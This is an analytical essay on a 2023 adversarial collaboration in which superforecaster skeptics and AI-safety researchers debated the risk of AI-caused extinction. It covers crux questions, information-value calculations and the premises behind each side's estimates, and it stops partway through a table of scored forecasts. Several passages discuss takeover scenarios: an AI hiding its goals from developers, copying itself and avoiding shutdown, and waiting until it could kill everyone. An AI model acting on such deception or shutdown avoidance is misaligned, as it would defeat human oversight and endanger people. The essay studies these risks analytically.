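The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All of them had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group was made up of safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Several of the concerned group also had good records on short-run forecasts, so the groups didn't divide neatly by forecasting skill.

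The project lasted eight weeks. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

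The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The organizers also asked them to spend about an hour on each of four more questions, some of which were reworked versions of the short ones. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk from AI would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated what the risk would have to be if it didn't.

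Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in March 2024. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* with a partly different list of authors. The subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

### Why the estimates moved

| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptical |
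|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Average at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Average at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, although the skeptics' average fell. Neither shift is good evidence of persuasion, because the median in a group of eleven is the sixth-highest answer, and one person's change caused the whole shift in each group. In the concerned group, the median would have stayed at 25% if one participant had not gone from 25% to 20%. That participant's estimate fell because relevant people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than the participant had expected.

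The project coincided with the arrival of GPT-4 and the first political reactions to it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three, including the one who made the largest change, from 60% to 30%, cited the response from policymakers or the public. Two gave reasons that look more like learning from the project. One had come to think, partly through the forum discussions, that AI might take over without killing everyone. The other had found the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species less bleak than expected. The sixth gave no reason.

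Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, but then came to expect that regulation would stall AI development and finished with a lower estimate than they started with. Another had overlooked that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died after that date. A third saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They noticed that this was inconsistent with their current estimate, because someone who expects to raise an estimate should raise it now, and multiplied it by ten, to 0.00001%.

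The groups also remained far apart on a question that did not require human extinction. The organizers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the skeptical group.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that the failure to persuade the skeptics counted heavily against the concerned side. The reader argued that the skeptics had good forecasting records and little to lose by admitting a mistake, whereas safety researchers would have to give up the belief that their work is among the most important in history. This worry about bias is reasonable, but the failure is weaker evidence than the reader thought because of how the skeptics were chosen. The organizers recruited skeptics who had given low estimates in a tournament that exposed them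 to months of argument about AI, which excluded any superforecaster whom those arguments had already moved above 1%.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, about 34% described a shift, 24% said there had been none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars could run studies together and look at the results, whereas the 2023 participants had to imagine evidence that would not exist for up to seven years.

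### How much an answer would be worth

To compare possible cruxes, the organizers needed to measure how much a person would learn from each answer. An alarming event may be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. But they saw only a 0.25% chance of that, so they could expect to learn almost nothing from the question.

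Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called the value of information, which is the expected fall in a person's uncertainty about the final question. Uncertainty here means entropy. For a probability p it is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when someone is certain either way, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. If U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI and C is the possible crux, then

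value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 0.8113 |
| If the development happens (20% chance) | 6.1% | 0.3314 |
| If it does not (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.8776 |

The expected entropy after the answer is 0.2 × 0.3314 + 0.8 × 0.8776, or 0.7684 bits, which is 0.0429 bits lower than now. Someone at 25% could learn at most 0.8113 bits, by finding out whether the catastrophe will happen, so this question provides about 5.3% of the maximum. Although uncertainty falls on average, the participant ends up less certain than before if the development doesn't happen, because 29.7% is closer to even odds than 25%.

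Dividing by the maximum makes the two groups easier to compare. A skeptic who gives a probability of 0.1% has little uncertainty left to reduce, so every question looks almost worthless to them in absolute terms.

The example matches the concerned group's median result when the organizers picked each person's most informative question. The skeptics' median was 9.5%. Both figures are probably too high. Most of the forecasts took ten minutes, and choosing the best of more than thirty rough answers tends to select those with large errors that make the question look more informative than it is.

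### The questions each side cared about

None of the questions about events by 2030 was that informative for a whole group. The table gives the median share of the maximum for some of these questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers officially declare war and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
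| Experts accept an in-principle solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts AI risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction will very probably exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
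| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. "Evaluators" means METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group.

Questions on several popular topics would not have changed the median person's estimate on either side. These topics included faster American growth, mandatory government testing of AI models, and whether AI could by itself write review articles and bestselling apps. Participants pointed out that growth of 4% would not be very surprising, since the US had managed it in the late 1990s. Some questions had no effect because of their exact wording. For example, both sides thought instrumental convergence was important, but four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not have changed their estimates, and some participants thought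 these would be easy to produce.

One longer-run question scored higher than all the others for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum. It asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the concerned group's lowest forecast was above the skeptics' highest. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no connection.

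Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two sides' most informative questions were almost entirely different, and that answering one side's questions would do little to persuade the other. This conclusion depends partly on their decision to rank the questions by absolute median value, which puts the question about the evaluators' finding eighth for the skeptics. Ranked by share of the maximum, it comes second for the skeptics and is also near the top for the concerned group. The evidence that both sides care about what AI systems can be shown to do is therefore somewhat stronger than the published ranking suggests.

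### Whose change of mind counts

Each side's best question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to 6% if alignment researchers halved their estimates, and rise to about 32% if they didn't. Of the nine skeptics who answered that question, seven would not have changed their estimates and two would have become less worried. One skeptic explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they were not convincing now, there was little reason to follow them when they changed their minds.

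The participants probably meant that they would be convinced by the same evidence as their peers, not that they would copy them. If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. A change of mind is much weaker evidence when it comes from people who you think reason badly.

This looks like an assumption held by only one group about whose judgment to trust, and it would help explain why months of discussion achieved so little. But the two questions differed in more than whose views changed. The question for the skeptics was about alignment researchers becoming less worried, which would bring those researchers closer to what the skeptics already believed. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% has little reason to lower it because someone else has dropped from 20% to 10%. The question about superforecasters was about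 a rise from 0.38% to at least 5%, which would have meant that the skeptics' own side had been badly wrong.

A fairer test would ask both groups about the same kind of surprise. Skeptics could say how they would change their own estimates if leading alignment researchers' estimates dropped to 0.1% and, separately, if they rose to 60%. Concerned participants could answer the same questions about superforecasters. The existing answers show some asymmetry in trust, because the concerned group would learn a little from the superforecasters, but they can't show how much of the difference between the groups' answers comes from trust and how much comes from the direction of the change.

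### Questions that would narrow or widen the gap

A question can be informative to both people in an argument without bringing them any closer. For this the organizers used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is the expected fall in the disagreement between two people. If their probabilities are a and b, their disagreement is

D = (a − b) × [log₁₀(a/(1 − a)) − log₁₀(b/(1 − b))]

This measure adds up what each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view, if the other turned out to be right. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary pair, Alice at 60% and Bob at 1%. The formula gives 0.59 × 2.17, or 1.28, the figure they report.

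The value of discrimination is D now minus the expected D once the answer is known. The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so the organizers calculated a compromise probability by converting each person's probability to odds, multiplying the two, and taking the square root. Alice gives human-level AI a 99% chance of arriving and Bob gives it 1%, so their compromise is 50%. If it arrives, both would put the risk at 60% and D would be zero. If it doesn't, Alice would stay at 60%, Bob would drop to about 0.4%, and D would be 1.53. The expected D is about 0.77, so the value of discrimination is 0.52, again as reported.

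The organizers calculated this for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best convergent crux, meaning the one with the largest expected fall for the median pair, was the evaluators' finding of dangerous abilities. It was also the best question for 49 of the pairs, counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions, while the runner-up was best for only seven. These are the forecasts of the median pair, under the aliases the organizers gave them:

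| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which makes a compromise of about 22%. The expected D is then 0.466, a fall of just over 5%. In percentage points, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, because they applied the 5% from the D scale to the gap in points.)

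Blake's view would hardly change whether or not evaluators find the abilities. The gap between Blake and Yael would grow if evaluators find them, and would shrink only if they haven't been found by 2030 and Yael becomes less worried.

The 5% also depends on the compromise probability. At Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected D would be 0.494, so the question wouldn't narrow the gap. At Blake's 15%, it would narrow the gap by nearly 10%. A consistent forecaster can't expect her estimate to fall on average, because it is already the weighted average of her two conditional estimates. The expected narrowing comes from Blake, who thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does and so expects her to be reassured. They disagree about a forecast for 2030, and will learn whose was closer.

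The same arithmetic explains the most divergent crux, the question of whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Learning the answer would widen the median pair's disagreement by an expected 10% or so. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, would keep her estimate either way. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, so the calculation used a compromise of about 5%, which put most of the weight on the case in which Riley becomes more worried. If both had accepted Riley's 20%, the expected widening would have been 0.3%. The 10% therefore results both from Claire's indifference to what alignment researchers think and from her doubt that they will change their minds.

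### What a weak crux can rule out

Much stronger cruxes are possible in principle. In another of the organizers' examples, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both think catastrophe is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Finding out whether the transformation happens would remove 99% of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that no single question is likely to help people who disagree a lot, since otherwise they would already disagree less. That doesn't follow, because people can disagree a lot about the risk when they disagree only about the answer to one question, as these two do.

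None of the real questions removed a large part of the gap between the two sides. This is evidence that they don't disagree mainly about what will happen by 2030. If they did, at least some of the questions about AI's abilities, its economic effects or government policy should have narrowed the gap substantially. Their differing premises probably concern later decades, or how to interpret the same events.

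This evidence is not conclusive, because the participants may have missed the best questions. The organizers also asked about one event at a time. Someone who would barely react to any single warning might take five of them seriously, but the separate results can't be added up to estimate the combined effect, because the events would tend to happen together. The skeptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they could consistently expect to change their minds. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%.

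Pairs also varied widely around the typical result. The question about dangerous abilities would remove 23% of the disagreement between Riley and a skeptic called Flint, while a few other pairs would disagree more. One concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 60% to 3% if evaluators found the abilities, reasoning that an AI willing to demonstrate them to its testers was probably safe.

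### Ten minutes or an hour

With eleven people in a group, recruiting one or two different people could have changed the question rankings. To estimate how much, Rosenberg and colleagues drew many hypothetical groups from the actual participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranked the questions again for each group.

The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top in almost every draw. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of draws, but the order of most other questions was largely due to chance. The organizers gave people a chance to correct contradictory answers but still discarded 13 sets of forecasts, four of them on the superforecaster question.

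A more serious doubt comes from a question that participants answered twice. It asked about two AI disasters, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, killing at least 100,000 or doing $10 billion of damage. These are the median estimates of existential risk if both happened by 2030:

| | After about ten minutes | After about an hour |
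|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 37% | 17% |
| Skeptical | 0.32% | 1.3% |

The concerned group started the project at 25%, so the disasters were a reason for them to worry more in the ten-minute version but less in the one-hour version. The skeptics moved the other way, and the ratio between the groups fell from more than 100 to about 13. The organizers had clarified some points in the one-hour version, such as not counting stock market losses as damage, which may have contributed to these changes. The concerned participants' one-hour answers also ranged from 6% to 90%, so their median could easily jump. Still, most of the crux rankings rest on ten-minute answers, and the one-hour answers might have produced a different list.

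Even the best crux had a wording problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought one of its requirements, that an AI avoid being shut down "in the wild", was ambiguous. On one reading, it was much harder to meet than the others, because a leading model needs specialized hardware and keeping it running elsewhere would take a team of human engineers.

Participants may also be poor at predicting how their own estimates would change. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if the US government adopted at least four of twelve listed AI policies by 2030, and about 23% if it did not, so the group seemed to expect the policies to matter little. During the same two months, three of its members lowered their estimates by 3, 5 and 30 percentage points, and all three cited political or public responses to AI.

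## The assumptions that the 2023 participants named

Forecasts for 2030 explained little of the gap between the two sides, so the organizers also looked for its causes in participants' forum posts, calls and final survey answers. Rosenberg and colleagues list beliefs that seemed more common on one side than the other. The list depends on how they read the comments, because they did not ask every participant whether they held each belief.

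### What the two sides agreed on

Both sides gave about a 90% chance that powerful AI, which would do nearly all economically relevant mental work better than people, would arrive by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
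| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI leads to the loss of more than half the population, but not extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly for other reasons to do with AI | 1% | 2.5% |
| Middling well-being | 10% | 25.5% |
| High well-being | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |

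The concerned group thought extinction was far more likely than the skeptics did, but it also gave a world of high well-being almost three times the probability that the skeptics gave it. The skeptics expected powerful AI to make less difference, whether good or bad.

The organizers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen. Some participants did not think such a displacement would necessarily be bad.

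Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries to pass between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Even if AI can do 95% of cognitive work, a long tail of important tasks may still need people, as they thought driverless cars had shown. Physical skills may take longer to develop than mental ones. AI may run out of useful training data, or cost too much to use widely.

Over the next thousand years, the two sides' forecasts were much closer. These are the median chances of at least one severe outcome from AI, meaning extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being:

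| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No such outcome in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies totals of 40% and 30%, but the three periods add up to 39% and almost 40%, because medians need not add up. The skeptics' highest figure is for the years after 2200, but that period lasts more than 800 years, and they thought the 22nd century was the most dangerous single century. The two groups seem to disagree about timing, with the skeptics expecting much the same trouble a century later.

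However, the two groups may have had different outcomes in mind. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction before 2100 add up to about 0.06%, so nearly all of their 7.6% came from misery and large losses of population. In the concerned group, extinction made up about two-thirds of the total for the severe outcomes. The organizers did not ask for the same breakdown after 2100, so similar totals over a thousand years don't show that the groups feared the same things.

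### Which outcome needs a chain of events

Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for AI to wipe out humanity. Someone would have to build a capable enough AI, and that AI would have to acquire a goal that called for killing people, find a way to do so, and defeat everyone who resisted. Three of the eleven skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the other side.

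The concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Teshi, one of its members, called the skeptics' reasoning "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure".

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose there are four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of going wrong and a 70% chance of going right. If a catastrophe requires all four to go wrong, its probability is

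0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%

If survival requires all four to go right, the probability of a catastrophe is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.76, or 76%

Two people can therefore agree on the chance of every step and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 90.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. In the middle row of the next table, each step still has a 30% chance of going wrong overall, but a failure at one step raises the chance of failure at the next to 80%.

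| How the steps are related | Catastrophe needs four failures | Catastrophe needs one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 76% |
| One failure makes the next likely | 15% | 47% |
| All four go right or wrong together | 30% | 30% |

The steps to an AI catastrophe are probably related. An AI that is clever enough to hide its goals from its developers may also be good at inventing weapons and avoiding shutdown. The more the steps depend on a common cause, such as the AI's capability, the less it matters whether someone starts from success or failure.

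The number of steps also affects the result. If someone splits each of the four steps in two and still gives each part a 30% chance of going wrong, the skeptics' calculation gives 0.007% and the concerned group's gives 94%. The probabilities ought to change when the steps become smaller, but people may not adjust them enough.

The argument about chains is partly about what a powerful AI would do if nobody managed to control it. The skeptics' multiplication makes sense if the AI would leave people alone unless several safeguards failed, and the concerned group's makes sense if it would get rid of people unless someone had solved several hard problems.

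A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left this argument out when they listed the concerned side's best points. The concerned group did list the skeptics' version. This is some evidence that the skeptics had missed a premise the other side relied on. But the survey asked for only the three best arguments, so the skeptics may have known about it and found it weak.

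### Base rates and extraordinary claims

Skeptics distrusted predictions of disaster because so many have failed. One skeptic, Blake, mentioned the fear that population growth would cause mass famine, the panic over Halley's Comet and the computer bug that people expected to cause chaos in 2000. Blake thought such predictions fail because the world is more complicated than the theories behind them.

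Some of the concerned group answered that AI would change the world too much for base rates to be a useful guide. Others used a different base rate, based on what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. After *Homo sapiens* appeared, other human species died out, and so did large mammals on most continents. If that comparison is the right one, the base rate is a reason to be alarmed about AI.

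Both records have weaknesses. A list of past predictions can't include a prediction of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to make the list. And humans evolved without anyone designing them, whereas developers can test an AI and change it. Wesley, a member of the concerned group, pointed out that when different comparisons suggest very different risks, nobody should start out extremely confident. This is a good argument against a starting estimate of one in a million, but it doesn't show that 20% is right.

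Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would destroy a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside machines much smarter than themselves.

The rule can't settle the matter, because it only covers how to treat claims people already find unlikely. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and another starts at 50%. Both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real. If both follow the rule correctly, the first person's estimate rises to about 1% and the second's to about 91%.

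In a call with Blake, Wesley agreed that it would take something extraordinary to end humanity. Wesley then asked Blake to imagine that aliens far more intelligent than people had landed on Earth and wanted a different atmosphere. Wesley said that if this would terrify Blake, they should discuss whether AI would be like the aliens, and if not, they disagreed about how easily humanity could survive anything at all. Blake would not choose because both doubts seemed plausible. Wesley could not see how those doubts led to an estimate of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for possibilities nobody had thought of, and Wesley wondered why nearly all of those should turn out well for people.

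### How fast societies change

Skeptics expected new technology to spread slowly, because people stay attached to old tools and companies need time to adopt new ones. James, a skeptic, described three delays: the time needed to build a superintelligent AI, the time before it became misaligned and the time it would need to kill everyone. James would have given a very different estimate for the 22nd century or later.

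The concerned group thought that AI might speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, replied that many technologies help produce more of themselves without causing explosive growth. For example, trucks deliver truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim also doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI back, since the big companies could have hired many more but chose not to.

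Xander, on the concerned side, answered that the number of people inventing things had been the main limit on economic growth. Raising a new generation takes about 20 years, but a company could build a data center and fill it with digital researchers much sooner. Dean, a skeptic, objected that data centers and chip factories also take years to build, and that an AI with only human abilities would have no quick way to avoid that delay.

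The disagreement also affected forecasts for 2030. The organizers asked whether the computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI would fall by 99% within one month. The median probability was 15% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics.

Believing that change will be slow is a good reason to expect less danger before 2100 but a weaker reason to expect less danger overall, and the skeptics' thousand-year forecasts reflect this.

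### How far to trust a long theoretical argument

The skeptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they would worry much about arguments that it might. They thought the arguments that AI could cause extinction used vague concepts, such as "intelligence", in long chains of reasoning that nobody could check. The concerned group knew that such arguments had often been wrong, but relied on them more for an event without a close precedent.

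One question about 2030 asked whether experts would accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues see this difference as a sign that the concerned group gives more weight to theory. But the concerned group would choose the experts, so the question also measured trust in those experts.

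Distrust of theory alone doesn't lead to a very low estimate. Suppose a skeptic thinks the argument for danger, if sound, would make a catastrophe 50% likely. If the skeptic gives the argument even a 10% chance of being sound, the risk is at least 5%. To reach the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, the skeptic would have to give it at most a 0.24% chance. The typical skeptic must therefore have been nearly certain that the argument was wrong, or thought the risk would be low even if the argument was mostly right.

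Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether trust in theory was a difference in worldview. One said the concerned group would be engaging in special pleading if it trusted long arguments only when they were about AI. Another thought the group had little choice, because people who expect a break with the past need a theory to explain why, whereas those who expect continuity can cite the past as evidence. In that case, the group's reliance on theory would be a consequence of its view of AI. A third reader accepted this explanation but said long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

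### How common dangerous goals would be

Skeptics thought that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which would require human extinction. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Others argued that deception and violence have large downsides, and that an AI would pick up human values because developers would train it on human data.

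The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, and answered that an AI's goal could endanger people even if it had nothing to do with them. An AI that gathered energy and materials for that goal could destroy humanity as a side effect, much as people have destroyed other species without wanting to.

Eve, a skeptic, raised a more technical objection, taken from Andrei Plakhov, who worked on AI at the Russian company Yandex. The standard example of a dangerous AI is one that tries to make as many paper clips as possible and takes over the world to get the metal. Plakhov argued that engineers don't set goals like this, and would instead ask for a large number of paper clips with limited time and resources. With the right limits, making a billion paper clips in six months would score higher than a quadrillion in a year. The AI might still steal or ignore safety rules, but it would gain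 nothing by conquering the Earth.

Wesley replied that a mathematical result about AI seeking power also covered systems with limited goals. Wesley added that machine learning researchers who worry about AI generally fear that it will understand what people want and not care, rather than that it will misunderstand instructions. Eve was unconvinced, because the example systems in the research Wesley cited did their tasks badly and showed no sign of a talent for deception.

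The two disagreed less than it sounded, since both accepted that an AI with a limited goal might steal or break the law. They disagreed about whether the same behavior would threaten humanity in a much more powerful system, and no experiment available in 2023 could have settled that question.

Doubts that AI would have dangerous goals can't explain all of the skeptics' low estimates. Gus, a skeptic, gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and suspected that some other skeptics would find that high. But Gus put the overall risk by 2100 at 0.5%. If Gus multiplied the steps, the other conditions together had about a 3% chance, so Gus's other doubts lowered the estimate much more than doubts about the AI's goals did. In Field's survey, too, the professions disagreed much less about self-preservation drives than about whether people can turn AIs off.

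### How hard it is to kill everyone

Skeptics emphasized how widely people are spread. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a town of almost 10,000 people in northern Canada that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike noted that about three-quarters of people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at a subsistence level. If they alone survived, there would still be more than 7 million people on Earth.

Under the project's definition, however, the survival of some people would not necessarily rule out an existential catastrophe. Wesley pointed out that a world of scattered farmers or hunter-gatherers could count as one because its economy would be so small. Blake replied that the economy would have to stay that small for a million years to count.

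Pascal, a member of the concerned group, asked whether the skeptics would change their minds if an AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, a skeptic, said yes. Pascal then suggested how powerful the AI would have to be. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would become about 66 times as large, and Pascal thought that killing everyone would probably still take more than 0.1% of the AI's resources unless it invented radically new technology. At 30% a year, the economy would become about 2,600 times as large, and it would be fairly likely that less than 0.1% would be enough. The exchange shifted the dispute from whether people could survive to how powerful AI would become.

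Another reason for doubt, Kim argued, was that a very powerful AI would have little need to exterminate people, while a weaker one might feel threatened by them but would be more likely to fail. Pascal had argued earlier in the discussion that an AI able to kill most people would be smart enough to wait until it could kill everyone.

Comparing two forecasts gives a rough idea of how much this premise matters. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was about 170 times the skeptics'. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the ratio was 32. The two outcomes don't overlap perfectly, but disagreement about how hard it would be to wipe out humanity might account for a factor of about five, and the groups would still have been far apart without it.

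### How well society would respond

Skeptics expected people to notice the danger and act. They expected developers to build in safeguards, governments to regulate AI, and some AI systems to detect others that had gone wrong. Several skeptics thought the concerned group paid too much attention to the technology and too little to the people who would decide how to use it.

The concerned group cited nuclear weapons and climate change as dangers that governments had known about for decades without, in the group's view, doing enough. They also argued that regulation usually comes after an accident, and that a company may accept a small chance of disaster for a large chance of wealth.

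In their forecasts for 2030, however, the skeptics often expected less government action than the concerned group did. The median skeptic gave a 10% chance that the US would require tests of AI systems before release, compared with 80% in the concerned group. The figures were 15% and 65% for the US adopting at least four of twelve listed AI policies. The skeptics gave the higher probability only on a separate question about AI regulation, 50% against 36%.

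The skeptics may have thought that governments, like everyone else, would move slowly and that there would be no emergency by 2030. The concerned group seems to have expected governments to act sooner but doubted that this would be enough. If so, the two groups disagreed more about how dangerous AI would be by the time society responded than about whether society would respond.

### Whether these premises belong to whole communities

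Because of how the organizers chose participants, the skeptics' premises may not be typical of superforecasters, and the concerned group's may not be typical of safety researchers. Suppose half of all superforecasters assume that humanity survives by default, and those who do usually put the risk below 1%. If organizers recruit only people who put the risk below 1%, nearly all of the superforecasters in the study will hold this assumption, and it will look typical of superforecasters in general.

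The study provides even less evidence about machine learning researchers, because they were not a separate group. Those with no interest in safety may share the skeptics' premises or give low estimates for different reasons.

Views also varied within each side. Dean, a skeptic, thought AI was only slightly more likely to kill 60% of humanity than to kill nearly everyone, while Hank, another skeptic, thought the 60% outcome was four or five times as likely. Pascal was in the concerned group but largely agreed with the skeptics about how hard it would be to cause extinction. At the end of the project, the most worried skeptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%. Their estimates were closer to each other than to anyone else's on their own side. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they were probably measuring many sets of views about AI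 risk rather than two.

Participants may also have started with a feeling about how dangerous AI is and looked for premises to support it afterwards. One skeptic multiplied an estimate by ten and admitted that there was "frankly very little in the way of logic" behind the change. The organizers also noticed that skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent more time on each question, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. If personality affects the estimates, the stated premises may partly be justifications for them.

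Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether the concerned group also trusts theoretical arguments more than the skeptics do in other debates. Researchers could give both groups long arguments about unrelated subjects, such as the future of the economy, and ask how convincing they are. If the concerned group trusted these arguments no more than the skeptics did, its trust in the case for AI risk would need another explanation.

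## Forecasts that have since been scored

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected slower progress in AI's abilities than the experts did, and in 2023 the skeptics argued that the world usually changes slowly. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's questions, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, and summarized the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

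| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Even a good forecast may give the actual result a small probability, because a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible scores. It is more informative to compare the probabilities the two groups gave. On each test, the experts gave the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the results are surely related, since better language models raise scores on all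 such tests, so the four may be little more evidence than one. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the more accurate view should now be between 68% and 98% confident that the experts do.

### The error both groups made

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI, though the experts came closer. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the experts expected an AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened in 2025.

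Both dates were at least five years too late, but comparing them in 2022 could not have revealed that shared error. It would have shown only the five-year gap between them, and might have prompted a search for a premise that made the superforecasters' date too late or the experts' too early. Averaging the two would have given a date between 2032 and 2033, which is further from the truth than the experts' answer.

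### Equal accuracy overall

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The forecasts about climate technology help to explain how the experts could do better on AI without doing better overall:

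| Result in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
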